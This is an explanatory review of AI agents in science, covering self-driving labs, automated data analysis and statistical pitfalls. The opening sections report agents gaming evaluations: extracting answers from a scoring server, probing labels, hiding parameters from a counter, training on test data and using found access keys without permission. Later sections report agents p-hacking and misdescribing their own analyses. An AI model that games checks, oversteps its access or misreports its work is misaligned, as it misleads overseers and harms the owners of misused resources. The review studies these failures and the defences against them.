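Agents that can try hundreds of times tend to find any way to raise the score without achieving the goal behind it. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they no longer needed the weak model. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge by reading. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. When there are only two possible labels, an agent can change one prediction and resubmit, and if the score rises, the new label is correct.

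The agents also reran the same method with many seeds and kept the best result. If 100 copies of one method differ only by chance, the top score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Limiting submissions helped only when the team cut them to about ten over hundreds of hours. A harder test set did not help much, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well there too. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks and recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

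On PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. Rank and colleagues use a language model to look for such cheating and give agents caught cheating the untrained model's score. Some agents also found access keys to other AI services and used them without permission to generate training data.

Ganesan reports four incidents with Infinity Machine, usually within one round of the search.

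- The task was to build the smallest model that could add two ten-digit numbers. Agents moved four of its five adjustable numbers into the program as constants, so that the counter found only one.
- On a problem about quantum codes, the scoring formula gave partial credit for near misses, and an unconfirmed solution outscored a confirmed one.
- In a search for planets, which dim a star's light slightly as they pass in front of it, agents submitted dips of 500–1200%. No star can lose more than 100% of its light.
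- After a repair to the planet scorer, an agent noticed that one-off dips still earned unlimited credit, and it submitted 240 of them.

In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the exploit in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. One set of agents listed the constants under "review risk", and the agent with 240 dips had written its plan in its notebook. Reading the notebooks is an easy check, though it would have missed the other two cases. The more reliable defences were a second score that agents never saw and tests of each verifier on known good and bad answers before the search began.

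Those tests can miss a fault in the verifier. In one of the runs without human involvement, the task was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons, fixed in advance, as possible. The record is 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the scoring range backwards, so the record scored 0.455 and a solution with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364 and been discarded. Two other agents and the automatic checks approved the task. The mistake did no harm because no agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, but Ganesan had made the same error by hand on another problem.

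### Code that runs but implements the wrong method

When a program crashes, the agent can read the error message, but it gets no such signal when the program runs the wrong experiment without crashing. Suppose a biologist asks an agent to predict growth from a yeast strain's genes and to test the predictions on strains the program has never seen. There are six cultures of each strain, and the agent randomly splits the cultures into training and test halves, so nearly every strain ends up in both. The program runs without errors and reports an excellent score, but it has mostly learned to recognise strains.

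Such mismatches are common when agents also write up their work, and were the most frequent integrity failure in the papers that Lee and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues guard against them by making each agent describe its method in a short paper before it trains anything. A second model rejects the method if the paper differs materially from the code or omits a detail needed to repeat the run. The agent cannot change the paper after seeing the results. The checker is a language model too, so it can miss errors, especially ones that the agents also tend to make.

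Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the automated research systems they surveyed had public code, but only 38% had public seeds or run records, which are needed to reproduce a result. So people outside a project can usually read the code but often can't confirm that it produced the published numbers.

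## Laboratory work by robots and people

An agent can start a computational experiment seconds after writing it. An experiment on yeast also needs someone or something to mix the medium, add the compound and put the plate in an incubator. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them. Many of these laboratories run a closed loop, in which the software uses the results to choose the next experiment without a person deciding.

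### From a written protocol to a robot's movements

Protocols written for people leave out a great deal. A biologist who reads "add X to 50 micromolar and grow overnight" knows where the bottle is and which pipette to use. A robot needs a source, a destination and a volume for every transfer. Suppose the bottle holds X at 10 millimolar and each well, one of the small hollows in a plastic plate, holds 200 microlitres. The volume to add is:

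volume = target concentration × well volume / stock concentration

The required volume of stock is 0.05 × 200 / 10, or 1 microlitre. Many pipetting robots are inaccurate at volumes this small, so the plan needs an extra step to dilute the stock tenfold, after which the robot adds 10 microlitres.

People usually translate experiments into instructions for robots, and the work is slow. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps of one robot experiment, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*. PNNL therefore built AutoLabs, a team of agents that turns a request in plain language into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. Before the instructions reach the robot, a language model checks them against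 a list covering units, timing and transfers between plates.

R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports tests of AutoLabs on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The final version's instructions loaded onto the robot every time for the first four experiments and had occasional problems on the fifth, which used several plates. But the robot fully carried out only two of the five, so loading correctly is a weak test of whether an experiment will work. Jiang (2026) tested ProtoPilot, a similar system for biology, on 294 tasks built from 98 expert protocols, and also scored whether the code was valid for the device and how real experiments turned out.

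### The Chalmers yeast system

The Chalmers system, which ran the yeast tests of arginine and caffeine described earlier, covers every step from recorded facts to measurements of cells. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rule-learning program turned the system's recorded facts, about 60,000 of them, into 735 logic programs, which are rules such as "this strain resists lithium less than normal".

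The team then used published measurements of amino acids in 4,678 yeast strains, each missing one gene. If the strains that fit the lithium rule tend to contain less arginine, a regression gives that rule a negative weight for arginine. This suggests testing whether adding arginine restores some resistance. Repeating this for other amino acids gave the 1,933 hypotheses, and the system tested highly weighted ones for glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine in the laboratory. Each test went through these steps.

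1. Language-model agents draft several plans and pick one. A person checks that it is safe.
2. Another agent rewrites the plan as a structured file. Software compares the file with the hypothesis and the laboratory's limits, and if a check fails, the agent tries again, up to three times.
3. Software assigns treatments to wells and calculates every volume. A liquid-handling robot fills the plate from stock solutions.
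4. The cultures grow for 20 hours while a plate reader records how cloudy they become.
5. A robot transfers the samples into methanol at −80°C, which halts the cells' chemistry, and passes them to a centrifuge. Another robot extracts the small molecules with hot ethanol.
6. A mass spectrometer identifies the molecules. It takes the samples in random order, so that slow drift in the instrument does not look like an effect of the treatment.
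7. Software discards outlying cultures and lists them, runs the statistics, and stores the results together with the plan and every prompt and reply.

About a third of the 976 samples that went through the mass spectrometer were reference samples for checking the instrument.

The system examined nine hypotheses, one of them using data it already had. For three, growth changed in the predicted direction and the effect was specific to the substance added. Of those three, only the hypothesis that arginine makes caffeine more harmful also passed the check that the substance had built up inside the cells.

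One new finding came from a failed experiment, in which glutamate did not have the predicted effect on yeast in formic acid. The system then looked for other molecules in the cells whose levels correlated with better growth. It tested the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate, which improved growth in the acid by about 7% per millimolar. Brunnsåker and colleagues caution that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast. If each does nearly as much damage as possible on its own, their combined effect will look milder than expected. In the failed experiment, the control amino acid, alanine, had cancelled nearly all the acid's damage, and a biologist might well have followed that up first.

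People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, reviewed the plans for safety, carried some plates between machines, and copied scripts and data between computers that were not on the same network. The team thinks a better laboratory layout and more specialised robots could remove most of the carrying. A current language model would probably write better plans than the 2024 version of GPT-4o that the team used, but it would not reduce the carrying.

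The system builds on robots that Ross King, its senior author, has worked on for more than 20 years. In January 2004, *Researchers Create Robot Scientist* described a machine that proposed what particular yeast genes do, then designed and ran experiments to find out. King's group then built Adam, which did the same kind of work on a larger scale. The group confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand and presented the robot in *Science* in 2009. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs, and the software that controls Eve also ran the Chalmers cultures. King had used the rule-learning method in drug design before he built the robots, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists that work alongside the robot papers.

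King said in 2004 that the experiments were designed and interpreted with "no human intellectual input", and the 2026 paper makes nearly the same claim, within a scope that people set. The main change is that a language model can plan tests the programmers did not lay out in advance, whereas the earlier robots worked in tightly controlled experimental spaces. King told The Brighter Side of News that people are still essential for setting priorities and interpreting the results' wider significance.

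### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Two systems from 2023 connected GPT-4 to chemistry equipment. Coscientist, a Carnegie Mellon University system unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, searched the web and the equipment's documentation, wrote code for a liquid handler and ran two well-known kinds of reaction that join carbon atoms. People moved the plates by hand. ChemCrow gave 18 chemistry tools to GPT-4 and sent its plans to a remote robotic platform, which made an insect repellent and three catalysts. If the platform rejected a plan, for example because a flask held too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the plan until the platform accepted it.

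Chemists already knew how to make these products. The experiments showed that a general language model could operate laboratory equipment, which was new, but they gave little evidence that it could discover anything in the laboratory.

### The dispute over A-Lab

In November 2023 the A-Lab team at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds, out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. The robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares that pattern with the one expected for the target compound.

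The method can confuse similar crystals. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one two elements may share positions at random. The patterns can differ by only a few faint peaks, so software checking for the ordered version may accept the disordered one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the claims and concluded that two thirds of the successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

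Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected the paper, explaining in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction software and "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake.

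Reviewers assessed the new analysis, which suggests that A-Lab probably made most of the materials it set out to make, although this is hard to reconcile with the two-thirds figure from Leeman and colleagues. The claim that A-Lab discovered dozens of materials in 17 days did not hold up. The robots worked well, and the weak points were interpreting the X-ray patterns and judging which materials were new.

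### GPT-5 and Ginkgo

A larger project paired OpenAI's GPT-5 with the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, to make a fluorescent protein cheaply. The method was cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds over six months.

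In each round GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, typically with 78 recipes in four wells each and the remaining wells for controls and calibration. Software rejected any design that broke the rules on volumes, controls or available ingredients. Robotic arms and a track moved the accepted plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept them at 30°C, usually for 20 hours, and measured their glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

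The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the published benchmark of $698. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory set that benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the 40% saving. A litre of the benchmark mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one about $1,283 (422 × 3.04 grams), so about half of the saving came from a cheaper mixture and half from more protein per litre. Roughly $330 of the $393 saved per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The standard procedure fixed both at amounts below the benchmark's, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them, though it did find recipes that kept output high with less of both. Before the third of the five follow-up rounds,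 Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and the DNA, and the team gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis tools and the benchmark paper. Performance jumped in that round, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

The $422 figure also comes from reactions that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' 384-well plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein. Another recipe did much better, making nearly three times as much protein as the benchmark in similar plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a second test detected nine.

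GPT-5 made few serious errors within these limits. Two of the 480 plates in the main experiment had fundamental flaws. In one, the model used some of the space reserved for a basic ingredient to fit in more of the others. In the second, a unit-conversion bug left only two sugars in each well. Both designs had passed an automatic check. Because other designs failed it, the team had GPT-5 write twice as many as the experiment needed.

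### General models at the controls

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, and GPT-5 only filled in the recipes. In August 2026 Anthropic released a system that gives a general model more direct control. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a common driver (software that passes commands to a device) for laboratory instruments and robot arms. It reduces each device to simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", and adds a file of facts an agent would otherwise lack, such as an arm's weight and safety limits.

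At Carnegie Mellon, an agent used the standard to coordinate a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, which ran on three computers with incompatible software. The researchers worked about three times faster than before when measuring how samples responded to different doses. An agent at QuEra, which builds quantum computers, developed a laser controller that recovers a lost laser setting without help 99.3% of the time. Anthropic's partners supplied these figures for the launch, so the figures probably represent the better cases.

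In a laser-alignment test, Claude moved the laser, looked at the beam through a camera and adjusted the laser again until it understood how its changes affected the beam. It then wrote an ordinary program that aligns the laser with one command. The model is needed to work out the procedure, but the program can then repeat it the same way each time with little computing.

### What still needs hands

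Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes A-Lab at night, when a jammed rack or an empty powder container can halt the robots. In A-Lab's early days, the team had to rig a fake finger to a machine so the robots could press its start button. The other laboratories depend on people in similar ways.

| Work | What people did |
|---|---|
| Preparing and loading | Ginkgo staff made the cell extract, mixed the stock solutions and loaded the machines |
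| Moving samples | Chalmers staff carried some plates between instruments |
| Repairs | An A-Lab student gets an alert in bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault remotely |
| Awkward materials | Ginkgo staff diluted or replaced reagents that formed solids or dispensed badly |
| Noticing physical faults | Genentech researchers had to guide Claude to see that foam in the samples was causing errors |

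Engineers can reduce the first three with more machinery. The last is harder to reduce because software has only the data its instruments collect. GPT-5's notebook did record that identical mixtures on one plate gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff then tested by hand which solutions were forming solids, changed them and brought the typical variation down to 17%. In Genentech's case, Claude mistook the foaming for a software bug. A technician who saw bubbles in a tube would probably not have made that mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

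### Repeated workflows and one-off work

Robots do best when they repeat one procedure with small variations. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, runs up to 2.2 million experiments a week by treating and photographing cells in 1,536-well plates. PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes light-emitting nanomaterials in flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*.

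Setting up a robot for a one-off experiment rarely saves time. Suppose programming the robot takes 80 hours, a person needs four hours to do the experiment by hand, and the robot still needs an hour of attention per run. Each run saves three hours, so it takes 27 runs to make up the programming time. If an agent cuts the programming to four hours, it takes two. This time saving is the strongest practical argument for systems such as AutoLabs. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* similarly attributes the underuse of many automated systems to their makers tuning them for one or two workflows. Ginkgo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but the calculation applies to any supplier's robots.

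Faster programming won't help if the material does not suit the machine. Most of the successes above involve small volumes of liquid in standard plates, or powders in identical cups. Dissecting an animal, or handling a tissue sample unlike the last one, fits neither format. Ginkgo had two flawed plates out of 480, while AutoLabs completed two experiments out of five. The tests were very different, but the gap is what one would expect between a narrow, well-rehearsed task and a varied one.

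### Limits that software cannot remove

If a yeast test takes ten hours of handling and 20 hours of growth, robots that handle samples ten times faster cut the total from 30 hours to 21. Even infinitely fast robots could not cut it below 20. Running 100 plates at once gives more results per round, but the biologist still waits 20 hours for growth before planning the next round. Few laboratories are close to this minimum. Six consecutive 20-hour reactions take five days, but the Ginkgo project took six months, much of it spent running hundreds of plates and improving the ingredients.

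The cost of equipment is another limit. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California has a $1 million system, run by one engineer and one microbiologist, for isolating gut microbes from cattle. PNNL's new Ginkgo installation cost $47 million. Remote laboratories spread equipment costs among scientists who pay per experiment, but each experiment still uses up plates and reagents. Smith and colleagues say these supplies now cost more than staff in an autonomous laboratory.

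Animal studies and clinical trials take longer still. A mouse lives for two or three years, so finding out whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long. A trial that follows every patient for a year can't finish until a year after the last one joins. If recruitment takes 18 months and analysis takes three, the trial lasts 33 months, and an AI that did the analysis instantly would save three months. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for the outcome, but first they need evidence from longer studies that the sign predicts the outcome.

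Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster, but a candidate still has to go through trials. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that "we fail 90 percent of the time". Ringeisen sees two ways forward. One is to run many more experiments at the same failure rate, which is where robots help most. The other, which the institute has chosen, is to build more accurate models of disease so that fewer drugs fail. This could save years by keeping poor drugs out of trials.

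## Analysing data and interpreting results

After a plate of yeast has grown for 20 hours, the biologist must use the measurements to draw a conclusion about compound X. Running the analysis gives an estimate, such as "X cut the growth rate by 12%". Interpreting it means judging whether X or the solvent caused the drop, whether 12% matters, and whether the result supports the idea that X makes the membrane leak. AI agents now run many analyses correctly but interpret the results much less reliably. They can also try dozens of analyses in minutes, which makes it easier to report an effect that does not exist.

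### From a data file to a finding

An analysis agent working on the yeast data would go through roughly these steps.

1. Inspect the files. The agent lists the columns, checks the units and works out which wells received which dose.
2. Clean the data. It drops wells where the plate reader failed and subtracts the cloudiness of the medium alone.
3. Choose a test. It decides what to compare, such as each dose with the solvent-only control, and which statistical method suits six cultures per group.
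4. Write and run code. It fits the growth curves, calculates the differences and fixes any errors that stop the program.
5. Plot the results. A chart can expose a problem that an average hides, such as a single culture that hardly grew.
6. State a finding. It reports the size of the effect, how uncertain the estimate is and what it takes the result to mean.

FutureHouse's data-analysis agent, Finch, works in a notebook, a document that holds code next to its output. It has one tool for editing and running the notebook and another for submitting a conclusion. One of its tasks is analysing data from flow cytometry, in which a machine passes cells through lasers and records how each one glows. Before comparing treatments, Finch has to draw boundaries on scatter plots to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells. This step deserves the closest reading, because experts can draw the boundaries differently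 without any of them being wrong, and Finch's own boundaries vary from run to run.

### Following an analysis plan

BixBench tests agents on real biological data. In its open-answer format, a language model compares the agent's reply with an expert's. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) reported in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* that their analysis agent scored 48.8% in this format, the best result at the time. The score rose to 64.4% when a second model matched each reply to the nearest multiple-choice option, which probably gave credit for some answers that were only roughly right.

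Scores vary widely by type of analysis. Finch scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks, according to *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), a commentary from ITIF, a Washington think tank. Finch's developers attribute the gap to the longer chains of reasoning in bioinformatics.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, in which agents had to redo the computational work of 20 published biology studies from the raw data, which averaged 67 gigabytes per study. This is harder than the task in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun a study's own code. The agents had to produce 138 result files in total, and a file passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep its main biological meaning. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 48% over the 20 studies. A task took 6.8 hours and cost $43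 on average. Newer models have come out since, so current scores are probably higher.

Agents did worst on the largest datasets, scoring 10% when a study had more than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 36% otherwise. They also did badly on results that took several processing steps to produce. Averaged over all the models, 24% of files three or more steps from the raw data passed, compared with 44% of files two steps away. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate. That can't fully explain the failures, though, because only 30% of files one step from the raw data passed.

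BixBench3's instructions named the tools, settings and comparisons for each analysis. Without these details, an agent that chose a different but valid method could have failed only because its output differed. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents carry out a planned analysis, but not how well they choose one or interpret its results.

### Robin

Robin, FutureHouse's system for drug discovery, uses its analyses to choose the next experiments. FutureHouse first described the work in May 2025 and published it in *Nature* a year later. Robin's main test was on dry age-related macular degeneration, which has few treatments and is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Researchers had already suggested using the kind of drug Robin found to treat the wet form of the disease, in which new blood vessels grow.

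Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how the literature agents, Crow and Falcon, alternated with Finch.

1. Given only the name of the disease, Robin wrote general questions about it. Crow answered them from 151 papers, and Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease.
2. Crow wrote a report on how to test each mechanism in cells. A language model compared the reports in pairs, and the winning plan was to help cells in the retina's supporting layer engulf more waste, a process called phagocytosis.
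3. Crow searched about 400 more papers, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote a longer report on each drug, and the language model ranked them.
4. People tested five of the top-ranked candidates on cells, using beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them.
5. Finch analysed the data and found that a laboratory compound, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. The compound blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
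6. Robin proposed measuring which genes the compound switched on or off. People ran the experiment, and Finch found that a gene called *ABCA1*, which helps cells pump out fats, had become three times as active.
7. Robin used the first round of results to propose new drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

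The laboratory results changed the second list. Once one ROCK blocker had worked, a sensible next candidate was a ROCK blocker already used in the eye. The second candidate in the *Nature* paper, KL001, was less obvious. Robin proposed that this experimental drug, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm, would also increase phagocytosis. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that to their knowledge nobody had suggested this mechanism before.

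The measured size of ripasudil's effect depended on the analysis. In the 2025 preprint, Finch reported that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, about four times the 1.75-fold increase that a person found when analysing the same experiment. Finch's figure in the *Nature* paper is 1.89-fold, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). The comparison between the two ROCK blockers, ripasudil and Y-27632, is also weak because the researchers tested them at different concentrations, 100 and 20 micromolar, which were the highest they found in the literature for each drug.

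Robin can reduce the effect of such variation by launching ten Finch runs on the same data and combining their conclusions. In the gene experiment, the same genes came up in more than half of eight runs. Combining runs filters out a mistake made by one run, but not one shared by most of them.

The *ABCA1* result shows that a correct analysis may not explain what it finds. The statistics leave almost no doubt that the gene became more active in treated cells, but they do not establish that *ABCA1* helps the cells clear waste. Ghareeb and colleagues say that any drug that increases phagocytosis might have the same effect on the gene.

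### What people did, and how much time Robin saved

People chose the disease, picked drugs from Robin's ranked lists and ran every physical experiment. They replaced the test material Robin had suggested, fragments of light-sensing cells, with beads that were easier to get. They also did the first processing of the genetic data, told Robin which type of analysis to run, and wrote the detailed prompts that Finch needed to give reliable results. Robin produced the hypotheses, the choice of assay and the main analyses, but Rodriques and colleagues overstate its share when they call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven".

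FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the mental work in one cycle of discovery from 872–937 human hours to less than two, a saving of at least 436-fold. Reading accounts for the largest share of those hours. ITIF reports that Robin went through 551 papers in about 30 minutes and that a person would have needed 540 hours, or nearly an hour per paper. FutureHouse's researchers allowed only 15 minutes per paper when they helped to estimate the time saved by Kosmos, a later system. At that rate, the reading would take a person 138 hours, and the overall saving would fall to a little over 200-fold. A specialist would probably need even less time, because they would already have read many of the papers.

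None of these figures includes laboratory work, and each drug test required the cells to cover the plate and then grow for another seven days.

Like Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs, Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia notes. The evidence for the method is also thin, since it comes from two rounds of drug tests for one disease. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" across the field.

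### Kosmos and Biomni

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes an existing dataset and a broad goal from a scientist and runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten literature searches and data analyses, stores summaries of the results in a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. On average, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run.

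Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

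With only 19 interpretive statements, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 77%. The gap still fits the evaluators' other complaints that Kosmos tended to make overly strong claims and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. It also invented unusual measures that were often sound but hard to understand.

In one run, Kosmos analysed data from an experiment on mice. Researchers had cooled the mice in a way that protected their brains from injury, then measured small molecules in the brain tissue. Without seeing the team's conclusions, Kosmos found the same main change, in the molecules that cells use to build DNA and RNA, and its estimates for the 15 most affected molecules almost exactly matched the team's. Kosmos then concluded that the cells were not making more of these molecules from scratch. The data could not support this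 conclusion, because they recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

Mitchener and colleagues estimated that an average Kosmos run does 4.1 months of a scientist's work. They allowed 15 minutes per paper and two hours for each of 166 analyses, or about 707 hours in total. Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos gave a higher average of 6.1 months. Both estimates measure the time a person would need to repeat the work, much of which a person might have skipped. Checking the results also takes time, because each of the three or four discoveries in a report rests on about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of those claims would be wrong, and Kosmos does not indicate which.

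Biomni, a Stanford University system published in *Science* in 2026, has a similarly large time saving but less evidence of accuracy. It gives a language model 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. One user uploaded more than 450 files on blood sugar, meals and physical activity and asked for interesting hypotheses. In 40 minutes, Biomni combined the files, drew charts and found patterns linking meals to body temperature. Jure Leskovec, the paper's senior author, estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours, according to Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research*. That would be a 90-fold saving, but it is one example and a developer's estimate. A large saving is believable because agents are good at the tedious work of cleaning and combining hundreds of files. The example doesn't establish that the patterns are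 real, and asking for anything interesting makes chance findings more likely.

### Why many analyses produce false findings

Statisticians summarise a test with a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no real effect. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. For k independent tests of a compound that does nothing, the chance of at least one false positive is:

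1 − 0.95^k

Suppose X does nothing and the biologist tests 20 unrelated features of the cells. The probability that all 20 tests correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. As with the comparison of several doses, a stricter threshold, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025, lowers that chance to just under 5%, but only if the biologist counts every test.

Counting the tests is difficult because many choices do not look like tests. The biologist could measure growth rate or final cloudiness, keep or drop the outer wells, and compare all doses or only the highest. These three choices give eight possible analyses. The eight share most of their data, so they are less likely to produce a false positive than eight independent tests, but the risk is still above 5%. The risk remains even if the biologist runs only one of them, as long as the data influenced which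 one. Statisticians call this problem the garden of forking paths.

One of Kosmos's discoveries may have this weakness. Kosmos was looking for a mechanism that links a DNA variant to type 2 diabetes. It took five nearby genes and searched several databases for signs that any of 12 proteins controlled them. One match was significant, for a protein called ATF3 (p = 0.042), and it depended on two of the five genes. Another entry for ATF3 gave p = 0.31. Unless the software had already corrected for the number of searches, chance would produce about one p-value this low. Mitchener and colleagues found outside evidence that links the variant to one of the genes, but this evidence does not test the role of ATF3.

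In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test fixed in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. The request invites agents to search for a significant result, so these rates don't apply to an agent told to run one named test. But many scientists give their agents similar instructions, as the Biomni user did.

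The agents sometimes tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. Their accounts of their own conduct were also unreliable. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

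### How agents' choices vary

Human analysts and AI agents can both reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated this kind of study with agents running on four language models, in 4,946 runs on three datasets, including the referee data. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and chose everything else. Agents often reached opposite conclusions. On a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the estimated effect varied among runs that passed an automatic check of their methods.

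In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data, and for some hypotheses a single choice of method explained up to 95% of the variation in their results. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. The question was too vague to have one answer, and both findings could be right, since the value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls.

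The choices also depended on the model. 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents chose one family of statistics to measure market efficiency, and all of the Claude Opus agents chose another. A scientist who asks the same model ten times may therefore see close agreement and mistake the model's tendency to pick one method for a robust result. Running two or three different models is a better check.

### Steering an agent to a wanted result

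Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Some agents received a neutral prompt, and others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Two further groups were told to look for analyses that supported it, in one case by openly searching for a significant result. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Most of this difference came from telling agents to look for support, while just describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect.

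An automatic auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results or unsuitable methods. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instructions to find support and 23% of those with the neutral prompt. The instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed. Each of those analyses may be defensible, so a reader who sees only one can't tell that someone steered the agent towards it. The models dated from 2025. Newer ones may resist such instructions better, but the zero-effect experiment gives little reason to expect much improvement.

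### Reducing the risk

The simplest protection is to fix the hypothesis and the test before the agent sees the data, but this removes much of the flexibility that makes an agent useful for exploring a dataset. A compromise is to split the data, so that the agent explores one half and runs its chosen test once on the other. But if the biologist has only six cultures per group, this leaves three per group for the test, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

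Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses all the data. After the agent has finished, they reset it and run it again, with the same prompt, on many random subsets of the data. They also run the original analysis on each subset and note where its p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported. They then calculate:

λ = share of these favourable subsets on which the agent chooses the analysis again / share of all subsets on which it does

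The corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 for the effect of X on growth rate. If it chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsets but on only 25% of all subsets, λ is 2.4 and the corrected p-value is 0.072, which is no longer significant. If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the data looked like, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. The correction requires many more runs of the agent and assumes that the agent's way of choosing becomes stable as the dataset grows.

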